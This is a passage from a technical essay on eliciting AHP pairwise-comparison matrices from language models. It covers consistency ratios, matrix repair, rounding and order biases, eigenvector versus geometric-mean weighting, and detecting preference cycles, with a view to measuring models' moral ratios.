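Researchers have begun using language models in place of the human experts who normally fill in AHP matrices. For example, *Large language models as virtual experts* (Memduhoğlu, Fulman and colleagues, 2026) tested models on weighting the criteria for siting a solar power plant. Several groups have also computed consistency ratios for the models' matrices, which compared decision criteria or products. Most of the groups wanted usable weights, so they treated inconsistency as a fault to correct.

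### How often the matrices pass

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the largest of these samples in *CritLens*, which describes a system that helps people choose products and hotels from customer reviews. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 20 decision objectives in areas such as travel, health and finance. For each objective, the model wrote a tree of criteria and compared the criteria within each group on Saaty's 1-to-9 scale. Of the resulting 117 matrices, 67 (57.3%) had a CR of at most 0.1. The mean CR was 0.105 and the maximum was 0.404.

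The system asks for four to six main criteria, with two to four narrower ones under each, so 97 of the 117 matrices should compare four items at most. Two criteria need only one answer, which can't conflict with anything, so any two-item matrices passed automatically. The pass rate among matrices that could have failed may therefore be below 57%. With three criteria, a CR of 0.105 means that the direct and indirect ratios differ by a factor of 2.7. This CR is still much better than the average of 0.39 for a respondent who knows the order of three items but picks the ratios at random.

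GPT-5.2 did better in an earlier study from the same group, *Doc2AHP* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which gave it about 20 expert documents and a single objective, choosing a family hotel. Over five runs, 89% of the matrices passed, with a mean CR of 0.043. The two studies differ in topic, prompt and background material, and their results don't show which difference mattered, so neither 57% nor 89% is a general pass rate for GPT-5.2. Two older, smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, produced passing matrices 71% and 87% of the time. One matrix from the 70B model had a CR of 1.39, which is worse than the average for random answers.

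People don't always do better. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, had pairs of law students weight criteria for legal questions, such as whether a trademark is generic. An expert had trained the students, but the researchers still discarded 12 of the 20 sets of answers as invalid or inconsistent. They also had four models work through AHP on 60 of the questions. They report the models' accuracy instead of CRs, so these results show whether AHP helps a model find the right answer, not whether its ratios fit a scale. GPT-4o-mini improved from 73.3% to 78.3% when its prompt laid out the AHP steps, and to 81.7% when a coordinating agent split the work among specialized agents. Mistral-7B fell from 68.3% to 43.3% when it took the steps one at a time.

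*Decision-Making Approach Using Large Language Models in Software Development Projects* (Kopp, Gamayun and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which four models compared four AI coding tools. Each model received the same structured prompt, with a blank for each number and a one-sentence explanation. The paper prints every answer, so readers can check them more closely.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
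|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot / Windsurf | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Copilot / Amazon Q | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Copilot / Tabnine | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Windsurf / Amazon Q | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1/5 |
| Windsurf / Tabnine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Amazon Q / Tabnine | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| CR as reported | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| CR from the exact eigenvalue | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The reported consistency ratios match those produced by a common shortcut that estimates the eigenvalue from column totals. The exact eigenvalues give lower ratios, and DeepSeek-R1, which Kopp and colleagues treated as a tolerable exception, is then well below the limit.

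The models disagree far more with each other than with themselves. GPT-5 rated Windsurf 3 times as good as Amazon Q, while DeepSeek-R1 rated it a fifth as good, a 15-fold difference. The researchers combined the four matrices by taking geometric means and interpreted the resulting CR of 0.02 as a sign of stable judgments between the models. But a low CR for the combined matrix shows only that the averages fit one scale, not that the models agree. Here they disagree about which tool comes second and which comes last.

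### How automatic repair works

Repair replaces a matrix that fails the cutoff with a nearby one that passes. The usual measure of distance is the sum of squared differences between the logarithms of the old and new ratios.

Suppose a model rates a hotel's location as 3 times as important as its comfort, comfort as 3 times as important as price, and location as 3 times as important as price. The consistency ratio (CR) of these ratings is 0.13. The smallest change on Saaty's scale that brings the CR below 0.1 is to raise the rating of location over price from 3 to 4, which gives a CR of 0.07.

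The method in CritLens can go further than this because it measures distance from a matrix built from a set of target weights. When a user drags a bar to change a criterion's weight, the target weights are the ones the user asked for. The program starts with the answers that affect the CR most and steps through Saaty's 17 values until the matrix passes. It avoids values such as 2.37 because a user can check "3 times as important" more easily.

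When nobody is dragging bars, a natural target for the repair is the set of weights that best fits the model's own answers. In the hotel example, those weights imply ratios of 2.1, 2.1 and 4.3, which round to 2, 2 and 4. The repaired matrix is perfectly consistent, but every original answer has changed. The repair probably worked similarly in the experiment with 117 matrices. All of them passed afterward, with a mean CR of 0.007 and a maximum of 0.037, whereas a search for the nearest passing matrix would have left many of them just under 0.1.

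*Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that weights criteria to judge which of two AI-written responses is better. The system represents each comparison as a range, which is narrower when the model states higher confidence. It accepts a consistency ratio of up to 0.15. If the ratio is higher, a program replaces the answers furthest from the values implied by indirect comparisons, and if the matrix still fails, the model writes a new one.

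Asking a model for a new matrix whenever one fails the consistency check selects for consistent matrices without making the model more consistent. If 57% of its matrices pass and each attempt is independent, 92% of tasks will have a passing matrix within three attempts.

Repair is reasonable if the aim is to make a decision. A buyer needs one set of weights, and some of the conflict among a model's answers is noise. CritLens users can overrule the result, or see which comparisons conflict and edit them. In one case study, a management professor lowered a matrix's CR from 0.183 to 0.080 with three such edits. He et al. also keep some of the information about conflict, by giving the AHP score less weight as the CR rises. Over 620 pairs of responses, their combined method raised the accuracy of a weak judge, gpt-oss-20b, from 69.8% to 77.6%, though it slightly lowered that of the strongest judge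 they tried. This gain comes from the whole procedure, so we can't tell how much repair contributed.

*Doc2AHP* provides more direct evidence by removing the consistency step and measuring how well the system ranked hotels. Without that step, the score for the top five fell from 0.993 to 0.977, where 1 is perfect. However, the full system scored 0.974 on the same task in the paper's main comparison. The full system's two scores differ by more than the claimed benefit of the consistency step, so the benefit could easily be chance.

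The same paper warns that conventional ways of repairing a matrix can distort what an expert meant. It proposes a "leader" agent that sets limits, such as requiring one criterion to be at least three times as important as another. These limits may keep the weights sensible, but the final matrix also depends on the leader's judgments.

Repair is unsuitable for diagnosis because it can turn a random matrix into a consistent one. A researcher who sees only repaired matrices can't distinguish a model with a stable scale from a model with none. A study of a model's values should keep the original answers, including those from failed attempts, and compute its measures from them.

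### One response or many conversations

A model that writes a whole matrix in one response can choose weights first and divide them to get every ratio. The CR then measures arithmetic and rounding, and it will be close to zero even if the model made up the weights. *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) does this with a program, which calculates the ratios from how well each criterion's scores separate two groups of texts, such as helpful and unhelpful reviews. The paper notes that this makes the matrix consistent by design, so its CR carries no information about the model's judgment.

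A prompt can also make consistency a goal. Kampourakis, Kavallieratos and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation*, asked ChatGPT 5 to simulate four experts comparing ten criteria for cybersecurity training platforms. They told it to reason step by step about every pair, fill in the matrix and verify that the CR was below 0.10. The resulting CR was 0.069, which the researchers present as a sign of consistent judgment. Because they had told the model to check the CR, the result is at least as much a sign that it followed instructions.

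That matrix also contains a large conflict. The model rated realism 7 times as important as scalability, and scalability 3 times as important as accessibility, which implies that realism is 21 times as important as accessibility. When the model compared those two directly, it answered 7, and even the scale's maximum of 9 is far below 21.

A high CR is more informative than a low one when the model writes a whole matrix at once. In CritLens, GPT-5.2 could have picked weights and divided them to get consistent ratios, but 43% of its matrices failed the consistency test. This suggests that it often chose a plausible number for each pair without making it consistent with the others.

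When each comparison is made in a separate conversation, the model can't adjust its ratios to fit one another, so any agreement among them has to come from something in the model that is present in every conversation. A low CR is therefore much better evidence of a scale than it would be if all the comparisons were made in one conversation. None of the studies described here gave a model the same comparisons both ways, so the size of the difference is unknown.

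A model that reasons before answering might, in each conversation, recall published estimates of how bad blindness and a broken leg are, and divide one by the other. Its answers could then agree across conversations because it used the same figures. The resulting scale would be real, but the model might only be quoting it, without using it in other judgments. A researcher can run the comparisons with and without reasoning, and read the reasoning for signs of borrowed figures. Asking for an explanation after the model gives its number is less useful, because the model has already committed to an answer.

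### Favoured numbers

All 24 answers in the coding-tool study are odd numbers on Saaty's scale or their reciprocals. The models presumably gave these because Saaty attached his main verbal labels to 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. But if a respondent uses only those numbers, three ratios above 1 can agree exactly only if they are 3, 3 and 9, since 3 × 3 = 9.

Even a respondent with a perfect scale would therefore look inconsistent. For example, four items with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 have true ratios of 2, 4 and 8. The nearest odd numbers on a logarithmic scale are 3, 5 and 9. This rounding alone gives the matrix a CR of about 0.03. Averaging over more conversations won't remove the error if the model rounds 2 to 3 every time.

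Favoured numbers can also make a matrix look more informative than it is. GPT-5 ranked the tools in the order Copilot, Windsurf, Amazon Q, Tabnine. It gave a 3 to each pair of neighbours in that ranking, a 5 to tools two places apart and a 7 to the first against the last. Anyone who knew the ranking, but not how much better one tool is than another, could produce the same matrix by counting places, with the same CR of 0.04. We can't tell whether GPT-5 did this, but the CR is no evidence against it.

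People have this habit too. In the study by Han and colleagues, one matrix from the law students has answers of 5, 5 and 7, although the first two imply that the third should be 25. Its consistency ratio is about 0.17.

Open-ended questions remove the labels, but a model may then favour round numbers such as 10 and 100. One way to estimate how much inconsistency this rounding causes is to fit weights to the answers, round the fitted ratios to the numbers the model uses, and compute the inconsistency of the rounded matrix. Only inconsistency beyond that level needs another explanation.

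### Asking only half the matrix

A study that asks about each pair only once and fills in the reciprocals can miss disagreement between a language model's answers in the two orders, which is easy to measure. Li (2025) had six models compare texts and estimated their error rates by presenting each pair in both orders. Where order might change the error rate, the method repeats the comparisons in both orders. The models gave preferences, not ratios, but the same design works for ratios.

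Suppose a model inflates the value of whichever item the question mentions first by a factor *b*, and the true ratio is *r*. Asked in the two directions, it will answer *br* and *b*/*r*. Reciprocity requires the product of the two answers to be 1, but here it is $b^2$, which reveals the bias. The true ratio is also recoverable, because

$$\sqrt{br \times \frac{r}{b}} = r.$$

Suppose the researcher asks about each pair only once, always naming the item that comes earlier in the list first. An indirect path includes the bias twice and the direct answer includes it once, so every triple is off by a factor of *b*. If *b* is 2 and there are four items, the CR is 0.046 whatever the true weights are. The matrix passes the consistency test, but the fitted weights overstate the ratio of the first item to the last by a factor of $2^{1.5}$, or about 2.8.

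Repair would make this matrix perfectly consistent but leave its weights distorted. In CritLens, Wu and colleagues cite models' sensitivity to position as one reason for adding repair and human review. Human review might catch the distorted weights.

### What this implies for moral values

These results are about criteria and products, so we can't use them to estimate how often a model's moral ratios would pass. They do show that we can't assume consistency just because a model is capable, or because it wrote all its answers together. The points about repair, rounding and reciprocity also apply to moral ratios, since they follow from arithmetic alone.

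Moral comparisons could be more consistent because they can use specific outcomes, such as preventing one death and preventing one case of blindness. "How much more important is safety than cost?" has no definite answer until someone says how much safety and how much money are at stake, and a model may imagine different amounts for different pairs. Maceika, Bugajev and Šostak (2025), in *Improving AHP consistency through cognitive collaboration with large language models*, make a related point about people, whose inconsistency they often attribute to not understanding the task. They favour explaining the question over correcting the answers mathematically.

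There are also reasons to expect a model's moral ratios to be less consistent than its ratios for coding tools. The merits of coding tools are partly matters of fact, and models are trained on many reviews that compare them. Few texts state how many broken legs are as bad as one death. Moral outcomes can also differ in value by factors of hundreds or thousands, which leaves more room for large conflicts between direct and indirect ratios. To settle the question, a study would need to collect moral ratios in separate conversations and in both directions, and report the answers before correcting any inconsistencies.

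## Deriving one scale: eigenvector or geometric mean

To find out what a model values most, and by how much, a researcher has to turn its ratios into weights. If the ratios conflict, the weights depend on the method. Most analysts use either Saaty's principal eigenvector or the row geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* entries in each row and takes the *n*th root. For the four-outcome matrix, with death over broken leg (A/C) still at 8, both methods give weights of about 0.71 for preventing a death, 0.21 for blindness, 0.06 for a broken leg and 0.01 for a week of flu. Preventing a death is worth 54.5 times as much as preventing a week of flu under the eigenvector method and 53.8 times as much under the geometric mean. With other matrices, the two methods can rank different items first.

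### Saaty's case for the eigenvector

Saaty's argument begins with row sums. Saaty (2013), in *On the Measurement of Intangibles*, defines one item as dominating another "in one step" if its row has the larger sum. In the example, the row for death adds up to 77, which is 0.734 of the total for all four rows. But row sums use only direct comparisons. Multiplying the matrix by itself brings in the indirect ones. In the squared matrix, the entry for death and broken leg adds up four two-step routes, which go through death itself, blindness, the broken leg itself and flu:

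$$1 \times 8 + 4 \times 4 + 8 \times 1 + 64 \times \tfrac14 = 48.$$

The average route therefore gives a ratio of 12. Cubing the matrix adds up all the three-step routes, and higher powers add up longer ones. Death's share of the row sums is 0.718 for the squared matrix and 0.713 for the cubed one, and it settles at 0.714 as the power increases. This is death's share of the principal eigenvector. Perron's theorem guarantees that the shares converge to those of the principal eigenvector for any positive matrix.

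Saaty also argued for the principal eigenvector on grounds of stability. Multiplying each column of the matrix by its weight and then summing each row gives a new set of weights. If the new weights differ from the old ones, it is unclear which set to use. Only the principal eigenvector produces the same weights again, up to a constant factor.

In *Decision-Making with the AHP*, Saaty rejects least squares, arguing that there are infinitely many ways to measure how close a set of weights comes to the answers, and that they often lead to contradictory results. He also argues that closeness is a poor guide to order, which he thinks priorities must capture. He considers any priorities derived from a strongly inconsistent matrix of judgments meaningless, including the eigenvector.

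### Least squares on logarithms

Williams and Crawford (1980), in *Analysis of Subjective Judgment Matrices*, a RAND report for the US Air Force, made the case for the geometric mean. With $l_{ij}$ as before for a logged answer and $b_i = \log w_i$ for a logged weight, the method minimizes the sum of squared log residuals:

$$S = \sum_{i<j}\left(l_{ij} - b_i + b_j\right)^2.$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $b_i$ is zero, so the residuals in each row add up to zero:

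$$\sum_j \left(l_{ij} - b_i + b_j\right) = 0.$$

The unit of the scale is arbitrary, so we can make the $b_j$ add up to zero. What remains is

$$b_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j l_{ij}.$$

Each weight is the geometric mean of its row, so its log is the average of the logs in that row. In base 2, the logs in the row for death are 0, 2, 3 and 6, which average 2.75, and those in the row for flu average −3. The difference is 5.75, so the weight for death is $2^{5.75}$, or 53.8, times the weight for flu. If the errors in the logged answers are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, these are also the maximum likelihood weights, the ones that make the observed answers most probable.

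The eigenvector and the geometric mean both count every indirect comparison and differ only in how they average them, so Saaty's argument about indirect comparisons favors the eigenvector less clearly than it seems to. The four routes from death to broken leg give ratios of 8, 16, 8 and 16. Their geometric mean is 11.3, which equals the ratio between the two geometric-mean weights. The geometric mean for longer routes is also 11.3, because reciprocity makes the logs of the middle steps average to zero.

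The same difference appears in the weights. Each comparison of item *i* with an item *j* gives an estimate of *i*'s weight, $a_{ij}w_j$. The eigenvector method makes $w_i$ proportional to the arithmetic mean of these estimates, and the geometric mean method makes it proportional to their geometric mean. If one estimate is twice the true weight and another is half of it, their geometric mean equals the true weight, but their arithmetic mean is 1.25 times the true weight.

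With three items, the eigenvector and the geometric mean give the same scale. The error factors in each row are 1, *d* and 1/*d*. Their sum is the same in every row, as the eigenvector method requires, and their product is 1, as the geometric mean requires.

### Five failures of the eigenvector

Bozóki and Csató describe five ways in which the eigenvector can behave badly. The row geometric mean avoids all of them.

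The eigenvector can depend on the direction of the question. Consider these ten answers, which together with their reciprocals form a matrix with a CR of 0.082:

| | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Item 2 | | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Item 3 | | | 9 | 5 |
| Item 4 | | | | 1 |

When the weights are scaled to add up to 100, the eigenvector gives the first item 36.6 and the second 39.0. Suppose the researcher had asked "how much worse?" rather than "how much better?" and received the reciprocal of each answer. The matrix's rows and columns would swap, and the eigenvector would measure how bad each item is. Inverting those weights to get values again gives the first item 40.6 and the second 36.4. The top item changes from the second to the first, even though the respondent's judgments are the same.

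*Right-left asymmetry of the eigenvector method* (Csató, 2023) compares the two directions' rankings on 18 million simulated matrices of four to nine items, made by adding errors to consistent matrices. For matrices of at least seven items with a CR near 0.1, the rank correlation was about 0.9, so the two directions ordered about one pair in twenty differently. Swaps can occur at a CR as low as 0.0007, but in that example both items have weights of 15.04 that differ only from the third decimal place. In a more troubling example, with a CR of 0.099, the top two items have weights of 38 and 33 in one direction and 33 and 38 in the other.

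Group incoherence arises when several people's answers are combined. Suppose a respondent values item 1 at twice item 3, item 2 at twice item 4, and item 3 at twice item 5, and considers all other pairs equal. A second respondent gives the same answers with items 3 and 5 swapped. The eigenvector puts item 1 ahead of item 2 for both respondents, by 23.1 to 22.4. But if we first combine their answers with geometric means, the eigenvector puts item 2 ahead, by 23.1 to 22.7. Item 1 now has two ratios of 1.41 where item 2 has one ratio of 2 and one of 1, and the second pair has the higher arithmetic mean. The row geometric mean ties the two items for both respondents and for the combined answers. Bozóki and Csató found no study of how often this happens.

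The eigenvector's ranking can also depend on how strongly the respondent expresses preferences. Bozóki and Csató use the results of a six-player chess tournament, entering *p* for each win and 1/*p* for each loss. Player 4's only win was against player 1, who won every other game. Players 2, 5 and 6 each won twice. If *p* is below about 3.5, the eigenvector ranks player 4 last. Above that, player 4 ranks ahead of players 2, 5 and 6, because the win over player 1 outweighs their extra wins. The results don't determine *p*, so the analyst has to choose it, as they must choose a number when a respondent says "strongly more important".

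This failure also occurs with real data. In a scheme for sharing Formula One prize money, each ratio compares how often one team's cars finished ahead of another's, and a power controls how unequal the shares are. For the 2014 season, the eigenvector gives McLaren a smaller share than Williams if the power is below 1.5 and a larger share if it is above. The row geometric mean gives them equal shares at every power. Bozóki and Csató cite no simulations for this failure.

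With the eigenvector method, an item can even lose rank when an answer changes in its favor. In one six-item matrix, raising the ratio of item 1 to item 2 from 0.3 to 0.5 moves item 1 from above item 5 to below it. The change lowers the weight of item 2. Item 3's weight depends heavily on item 2's, because the ratio of item 3 to item 2 is 5, and item 1's weight depends on item 3's, with a ratio of 8. Item 1 loses more through this indirect effect than it gains directly. This can't happen with the geometric mean, because raising the ratio of item 1 to item 2 increases the product of the first row, reduces that of the second and leaves the others unchanged.

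Csató and Petróczy checked all 24 million four-item matrices on Saaty's scale and found no instance of this failure. In millions of larger random matrices, they found that an item's rank never moved against the direction of the answer when the CR was below 0.2, but did so at a rate of around 2% when inconsistency was severe. This failure is therefore unlikely to affect a matrix that passes or nearly passes Saaty's cutoff.

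Finally, the eigenvector can be Pareto inefficient, meaning another set of weights fits at least one answer better and none worse. Bozóki and Csató give a four-item matrix, with a CR of 0.074, in which the first item's ratios to the others are 2, 4 and 7. The eigenvector implies 1.96, 3.63 and 6.52, all too low. Raising the first weight by about 2% changes these to 2, 3.71 and 6.66, which improves all three fits. The other ratios stay the same because they don't involve the first item.

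This failure is fairly common in small random matrices. In *Efficiency of the singular vector of a reciprocal matrix*, Furtado and Johnson (2024) generated 10,000 random matrices of each size and found an inefficient eigenvector in 10% of those with four or five items, 3.7% of those with nine and 0.1% of those with twenty. These rates may not apply to a respondent with some scale in mind, whose answers would be less random. The eigenvector can be inefficient at any level of inconsistency, but never when changing a single answer would make the matrix consistent. The four-outcome matrix meets that condition, so its eigenvector is efficient.

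Furtado and Johnson (2026), in *Rank Reversals in Efficient Vectors for Pairwise Comparisons*, note that an inconsistent matrix has infinitely many efficient sets of weights, so efficiency alone doesn't determine the scale. They also give exact limits on the ratios these weights allow. For the four-outcome matrix, death over broken leg can be anything from 8 to 16, and death over flu from 32 to 64. The geometric mean gives 11.3 for death over broken leg, a compromise between the direct answer of 8 and two indirect routes that give 16. If the 8 was a slip, 16 would be the better value. Minimizing the sum of absolute log residuals, instead of their squares, would give 16 here, because that puts all the error on one answer.

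### Tran's two theorems

The geometric mean and the eigenvector belong to one family of methods. To get a member of the family, raise every ratio to a power *k*, find the eigenvector of the new matrix, and take the *k*th root of each weight. With *k* equal to 1, this is the ordinary eigenvector. Tran (2012), in *HodgeRank Is the Limit of Perron Rank*, proved that as *k* approaches zero, the weights approach the row geometric means. (HodgeRank is another name for the geometric-mean method, and Perron Rank for the eigenvector.)

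The averages described earlier help to explain why. The eigenvector of the powered matrix makes $w_i^k$ proportional to the arithmetic mean of the powered estimates, so

$$w_i \propto \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \left(a_{ij}w_j\right)^k\right]^{1/k}.$$

This formula is a power mean. It equals the arithmetic mean when *k* is 1 and approaches the geometric mean as *k* shrinks to zero. As *k* grows without limit, it approaches the largest estimate, and the ranking approaches that of a third method.

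Tran used only positive powers, but the formula also works at −1, where it becomes the harmonic mean. A power of −1 turns each ratio into its reciprocal, just as reversing the question does. So the eigenvector for "how much better?" corresponds to a power of 1, the inverted eigenvector for "how much worse?" corresponds to −1, and the geometric mean is halfway between them at zero. For the four-outcome matrix, a death is worth 54.5 weeks of flu by the eigenvector, 53.8 by the geometric mean and 52.9 by the inverted eigenvector. This fits Csató's simulations, in which the geometric mean was almost exactly midway between the two eigenvectors when the CR was below 0.1.

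Tran (2011), in *Pairwise Ranking*, also proved that for any two rankings of the same four or more items, even exact opposites, some matrix gives the first ranking under the eigenvector and the second under the geometric mean. The theorem doesn't show how common such matrices are, but it means we can't assume without checking that both methods will give the same ranking, especially for items whose weights are close.

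### Averaging over prompts and samples

When a study asks a model the same questions in several wordings, the prompts and samples correspond to the people in a group decision. A researcher can average the answers for each pair and fit weights once, or fit weights to each sample's matrix and then average the weights.

The answers for a pair should be combined with a geometric mean. If a model answers 4 half the time and 1/4 the other half, the arithmetic mean is about 2.1 whichever item comes first, so each item appears to be worth about twice the other. The geometric mean is 1, which makes the items equal. Saaty combined different people's judgments this way, and he cites a proof that no other method of combining them preserves reciprocity. Oddly, he preferred arithmetic averaging within a single respondent's matrix.

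With geometric-mean weights, the order of the steps doesn't matter. If there are *R* complete matrices and $l_{ij}^{(r)}$ is a logged answer in the *r*th, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j\left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_r l_{ij}^{(r)}\right) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_r\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j l_{ij}^{(r)}\right).$$

The left side averages the answers before fitting and the right side averages the logged weights afterward.

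The eigenvector method does not guarantee this. Csató gives an example of two respondents with exactly opposite preferences: where one answers 9, the other answers 1/9. Averaging their answers makes every ratio 1, so all four items tie. But each respondent's eigenvector ranks the second item above the first, by 35.0 to 32.4 for one and 9.05 to 8.86 for the other. Any reasonable average of those weights would keep the second item ahead. Two prompts with equal and opposite biases could produce the same spurious preference in a model.

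The eigenvector method has another problem when every comparison takes place in its own conversation. Any grouping of single answers into matrices is then arbitrary, because the seventeenth answer about death and blindness has no special connection to the seventeenth answer about blindness and a broken leg. The average of the resulting eigenvectors can depend on the grouping, whereas the average of the logged geometric-mean weights depends only on the total of the logged answers for each pair.

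Prompts are a more natural grouping, since all the answers to one wording share its effects. If one wording has a hundred samples and another has ten, a researcher who wants the wordings to count equally should average within each wording first. Fitting each wording separately is also useful, because an average can hide instability. In AHP research on groups of people, *Dispersion of group judgments* similarly advises considering the spread of answers around their geometric mean before a group relies on the result.

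### Stretched and compressed ratios

Some models may exaggerate all their ratios, while others keep them close to 1. Suppose a model's answers are the true ratios, including any conflicts among them, raised to some power *k*. This multiplies the logarithm of every answer by *k*, and so also the logarithm of every geometric-mean weight. The geometric mean's ranking stays the same, but the eigenvector's ranking may change, as it did in the chess tournament.

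The relative sizes of the gaps also stay the same. In the four-outcome example, the logged geometric-mean weights are 5.75 for death, 4 for blindness, 2.25 for a broken leg and 0 for flu. Blindness is about 70% of the way from flu to death on this scale, and it would stay there if the model compressed every ratio to its square root.

Researchers can't determine the true spread from the matrix alone, as the earlier example of halved logarithms showed. If two models have the same ranking and relative gaps but one gives more widely spread ratios, they may hold different values or only use numbers differently. Dividing each model's logged weights by their range removes the difference in spread, so researchers can compare the rankings and relative gaps. To recover the true spread, they would need evidence from outside the matrix, such as a pair of outcomes whose true ratio is already agreed, and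 few such pairs are available for moral values.

### Missing and unequally reliable answers

The simple formula for the geometric mean needs one answer for every pair, all equally reliable. Williams and Crawford extended the least-squares version to pairs with several answers or none. A further step is to give each pair a weight of its own, $\omega_{ij}$, and minimize

$$S_\omega = \sum_{i<j}\omega_{ij}\left(l_{ij} - b_i + b_j\right)^2.$$

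Setting the derivatives to zero gives one linear equation per item:

$$b_i = \frac{\sum_j \omega_{ij}\left(l_{ij} + b_j\right)}{\sum_j \omega_{ij}}.$$

Each logged weight is now a weighted average of the estimates from the item's comparisons. Once one item's logged weight is fixed at zero, any regression program can solve these equations together. The solution is unique if the answered comparisons link all the items, which is the same condition as when filling gaps for the CR.

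A missing answer gets a weight of zero, so it doesn't have to be filled in before the fit. If the model refuses to compare a death with a week of flu, the fit to the other five answers again puts that ratio at about 45.

When some answers are less reliable than others, the standard method is to weight each average by the inverse of its variance. Suppose the six averages have equal numbers of samples, but single answers for death over broken leg have twice the standard deviation of the others on the log scale. That comparison then gets a quarter of the weight of each of the others. Its fitted ratio rises from 11.3 to 13.9, closer to the 16 that the indirect routes imply, and death over flu rises from 54 to 60.

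With language models, inverse variance can mislead. A model that answers "10" every time has a variance near zero, so its answer would get nearly unlimited weight, although it may only be a favored number. A safer weight also allows for the persistent discrepancies that extra samples can't remove:

$$\omega_{ij} = \frac{1}{\tau^2 + s_{ij}^2/r_{ij}}.$$

Here $s_{ij}^2$ is the variance of single logged answers for the pair, $r_{ij}$ is the number of samples, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the persistent discrepancies. The misfit of an initial unweighted fit can help estimate $\tau^2$. The formula comes from methods for combining studies that differ by more than sampling error, and applying it to a model's ratios is an inference. With many samples per pair, $\tau^2$ dominates and the weights become nearly equal, so for a complete matrix the result is close to the ordinary geometric mean.

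### Which method to use

For most matrices that pass Saaty's cutoff, the choice of method has little effect on the weights. Williams and Crawford started from known scales of five, seven and ten items, added random errors to the ratios, and compared how well each method recovered the scale. The two were almost equally accurate when the errors were small, but the geometric mean was more accurate when they were large, and this held for two quite different error distributions.

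Their report also includes a car buyer's comparisons of status, cost, economy and size. The matrix has a CR of about 0.17, well over the cutoff, but both methods rank the criteria in the same order, and their weights differ by at most 0.014. *The Use of Judgment Matrices in Subjective Workload Assessment* re-examined data from nine experiments and found that the two methods were equally sensitive to the experimental manipulations.

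The two methods are most likely to give different rankings when there are at least four items, the answers conflict substantially, and two weights are close together. A researcher can compute both rankings and compare them. If they order a pair differently, the answers don't determine which item ranks higher, and it would be a mistake to report either order as the model's preference.

The geometric mean is better for diagnosing whether a model has a scale. A diagnosis shouldn't depend on which way round the researcher asked the questions, how the separate conversations were grouped, or whether the model tends to exaggerate. Least squares also gives a log residual for each answer and separates the part of the matrix that fits a scale from the part that runs in cycles. The eigenvalue is still useful for computing a CR to compare with published AHP results, but the weights can come from the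 geometric mean.

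## Cycles: counting them, locating them and deciding what to do

In the four-outcome matrix, the answer for death over broken leg (A/C) is the wrong size, but the order of the outcomes is still clear. A model's answers could also conflict about order. They might rank preventing blindness above preventing deafness, preventing deafness above preventing the loss of a hand, and preventing the loss of a hand above preventing blindness. This is a cycle, and no set of weights can fit all three preferences. Decision analysts call it ordinal inconsistency, and they call a conflict over the sizes of ratios cardinal inconsistency. Pant and colleagues point out that every cycle also involves a conflict over size, though such conflicts can occur without a cycle.

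### Cycles that pass the cutoff

Suppose the model gives a ratio of 1.2 for each of the three preferences. The first two ratios imply that preventing blindness is worth 1.44 times as much as preventing the loss of a hand, but the direct answer is 1/1.2, or 0.83. The mismatch factor is 1.2³, or 1.73, and splitting it equally leaves each answer off by 1.2. The largest eigenvalue is therefore

$$\lambda_{\max} = 1 + 1.2 + \frac{1}{1.2} = 3.033,$$

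which gives a consistency ratio (CR) of 0.03. The cycle passes even the strict limit of 0.05 for three items. Death, blindness and broken leg on their own, with ratios of 4, 4 and 8, have a CR of 0.051 and just fail that limit, although nobody could mistake their order. The CR measures how badly the ratios fit a scale, and when items are nearly equal, a small misfit is enough to turn their order into a circle.

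On Saaty's whole-number scale, a three-item cycle can't pass, because the smallest ratio above 1 is 2 and a cycle of three 2s has a CR of 0.48. Larger matrices are less protected. Kwiesielewicz and van Uden pointed out in *Inconsistent and contradictory judgements in pairwise comparison method* (2004) that a matrix can pass the test and still contradict itself. Iida, in *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix*, reprints one of their examples. Three of its eight items tie at the top, four tie at the bottom, and one sits between them. A single answer runs backwards, rating a bottom item at twice a top item when all six indirect comparisons make it worth a quarter. The CR is about 0.05. (Iida's table prints that answer as 4, but the reported consistency index only fits a 2.)

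Mikhailov and Siraj, in *Improving the Ordinal Inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices*, give a more troubling case:

| | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 7/4 | 3/4 | 5/2 | 7/4 |
| Item 2 | | 3/4 | 9/4 | 9/4 |
| Item 3 | | | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Item 4 | | | | 5/8 |

Items 1, 2, 5 and 4 rank in that order, from best to worst, with no cycles among them. Item 3 beats items 1 and 2 but loses to items 5 and 4, by 4 to 3 each time. The matrix therefore contains four three-way cycles, and its CR is 0.083. The eigenvector and the geometric mean both put item 3 in the middle, and the resulting ranking contradicts four of the ten answers.

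In *A heuristic method to rectify intransitive judgments in pairwise comparison matrices*, Siraj, Mikhailov and Keane (2012) found cycles in a relatively high percentage of simulated matrices that passed Saaty's cutoff. *On Axiomatization of Inconsistency Indicators for Pairwise Comparisons* (2013) quotes another simulation in which fewer matrices passed as the number of items grew, but those that passed contained more contradictory judgments. Language models may differ from simulated respondents, and none of the four models' matrices in the coding-tool study contains a cycle. Still, a study that reports only the CR can't rule out cycles.

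### Counting circular triples

Kendall and Babington Smith published the standard method for counting cycles in 1940. It uses only which item wins each comparison and ignores the sizes of the ratios. When a respondent has compared every pair and declared no ties, counting cycles of three items is enough, because a set without three-item cycles cannot contain longer cycles.

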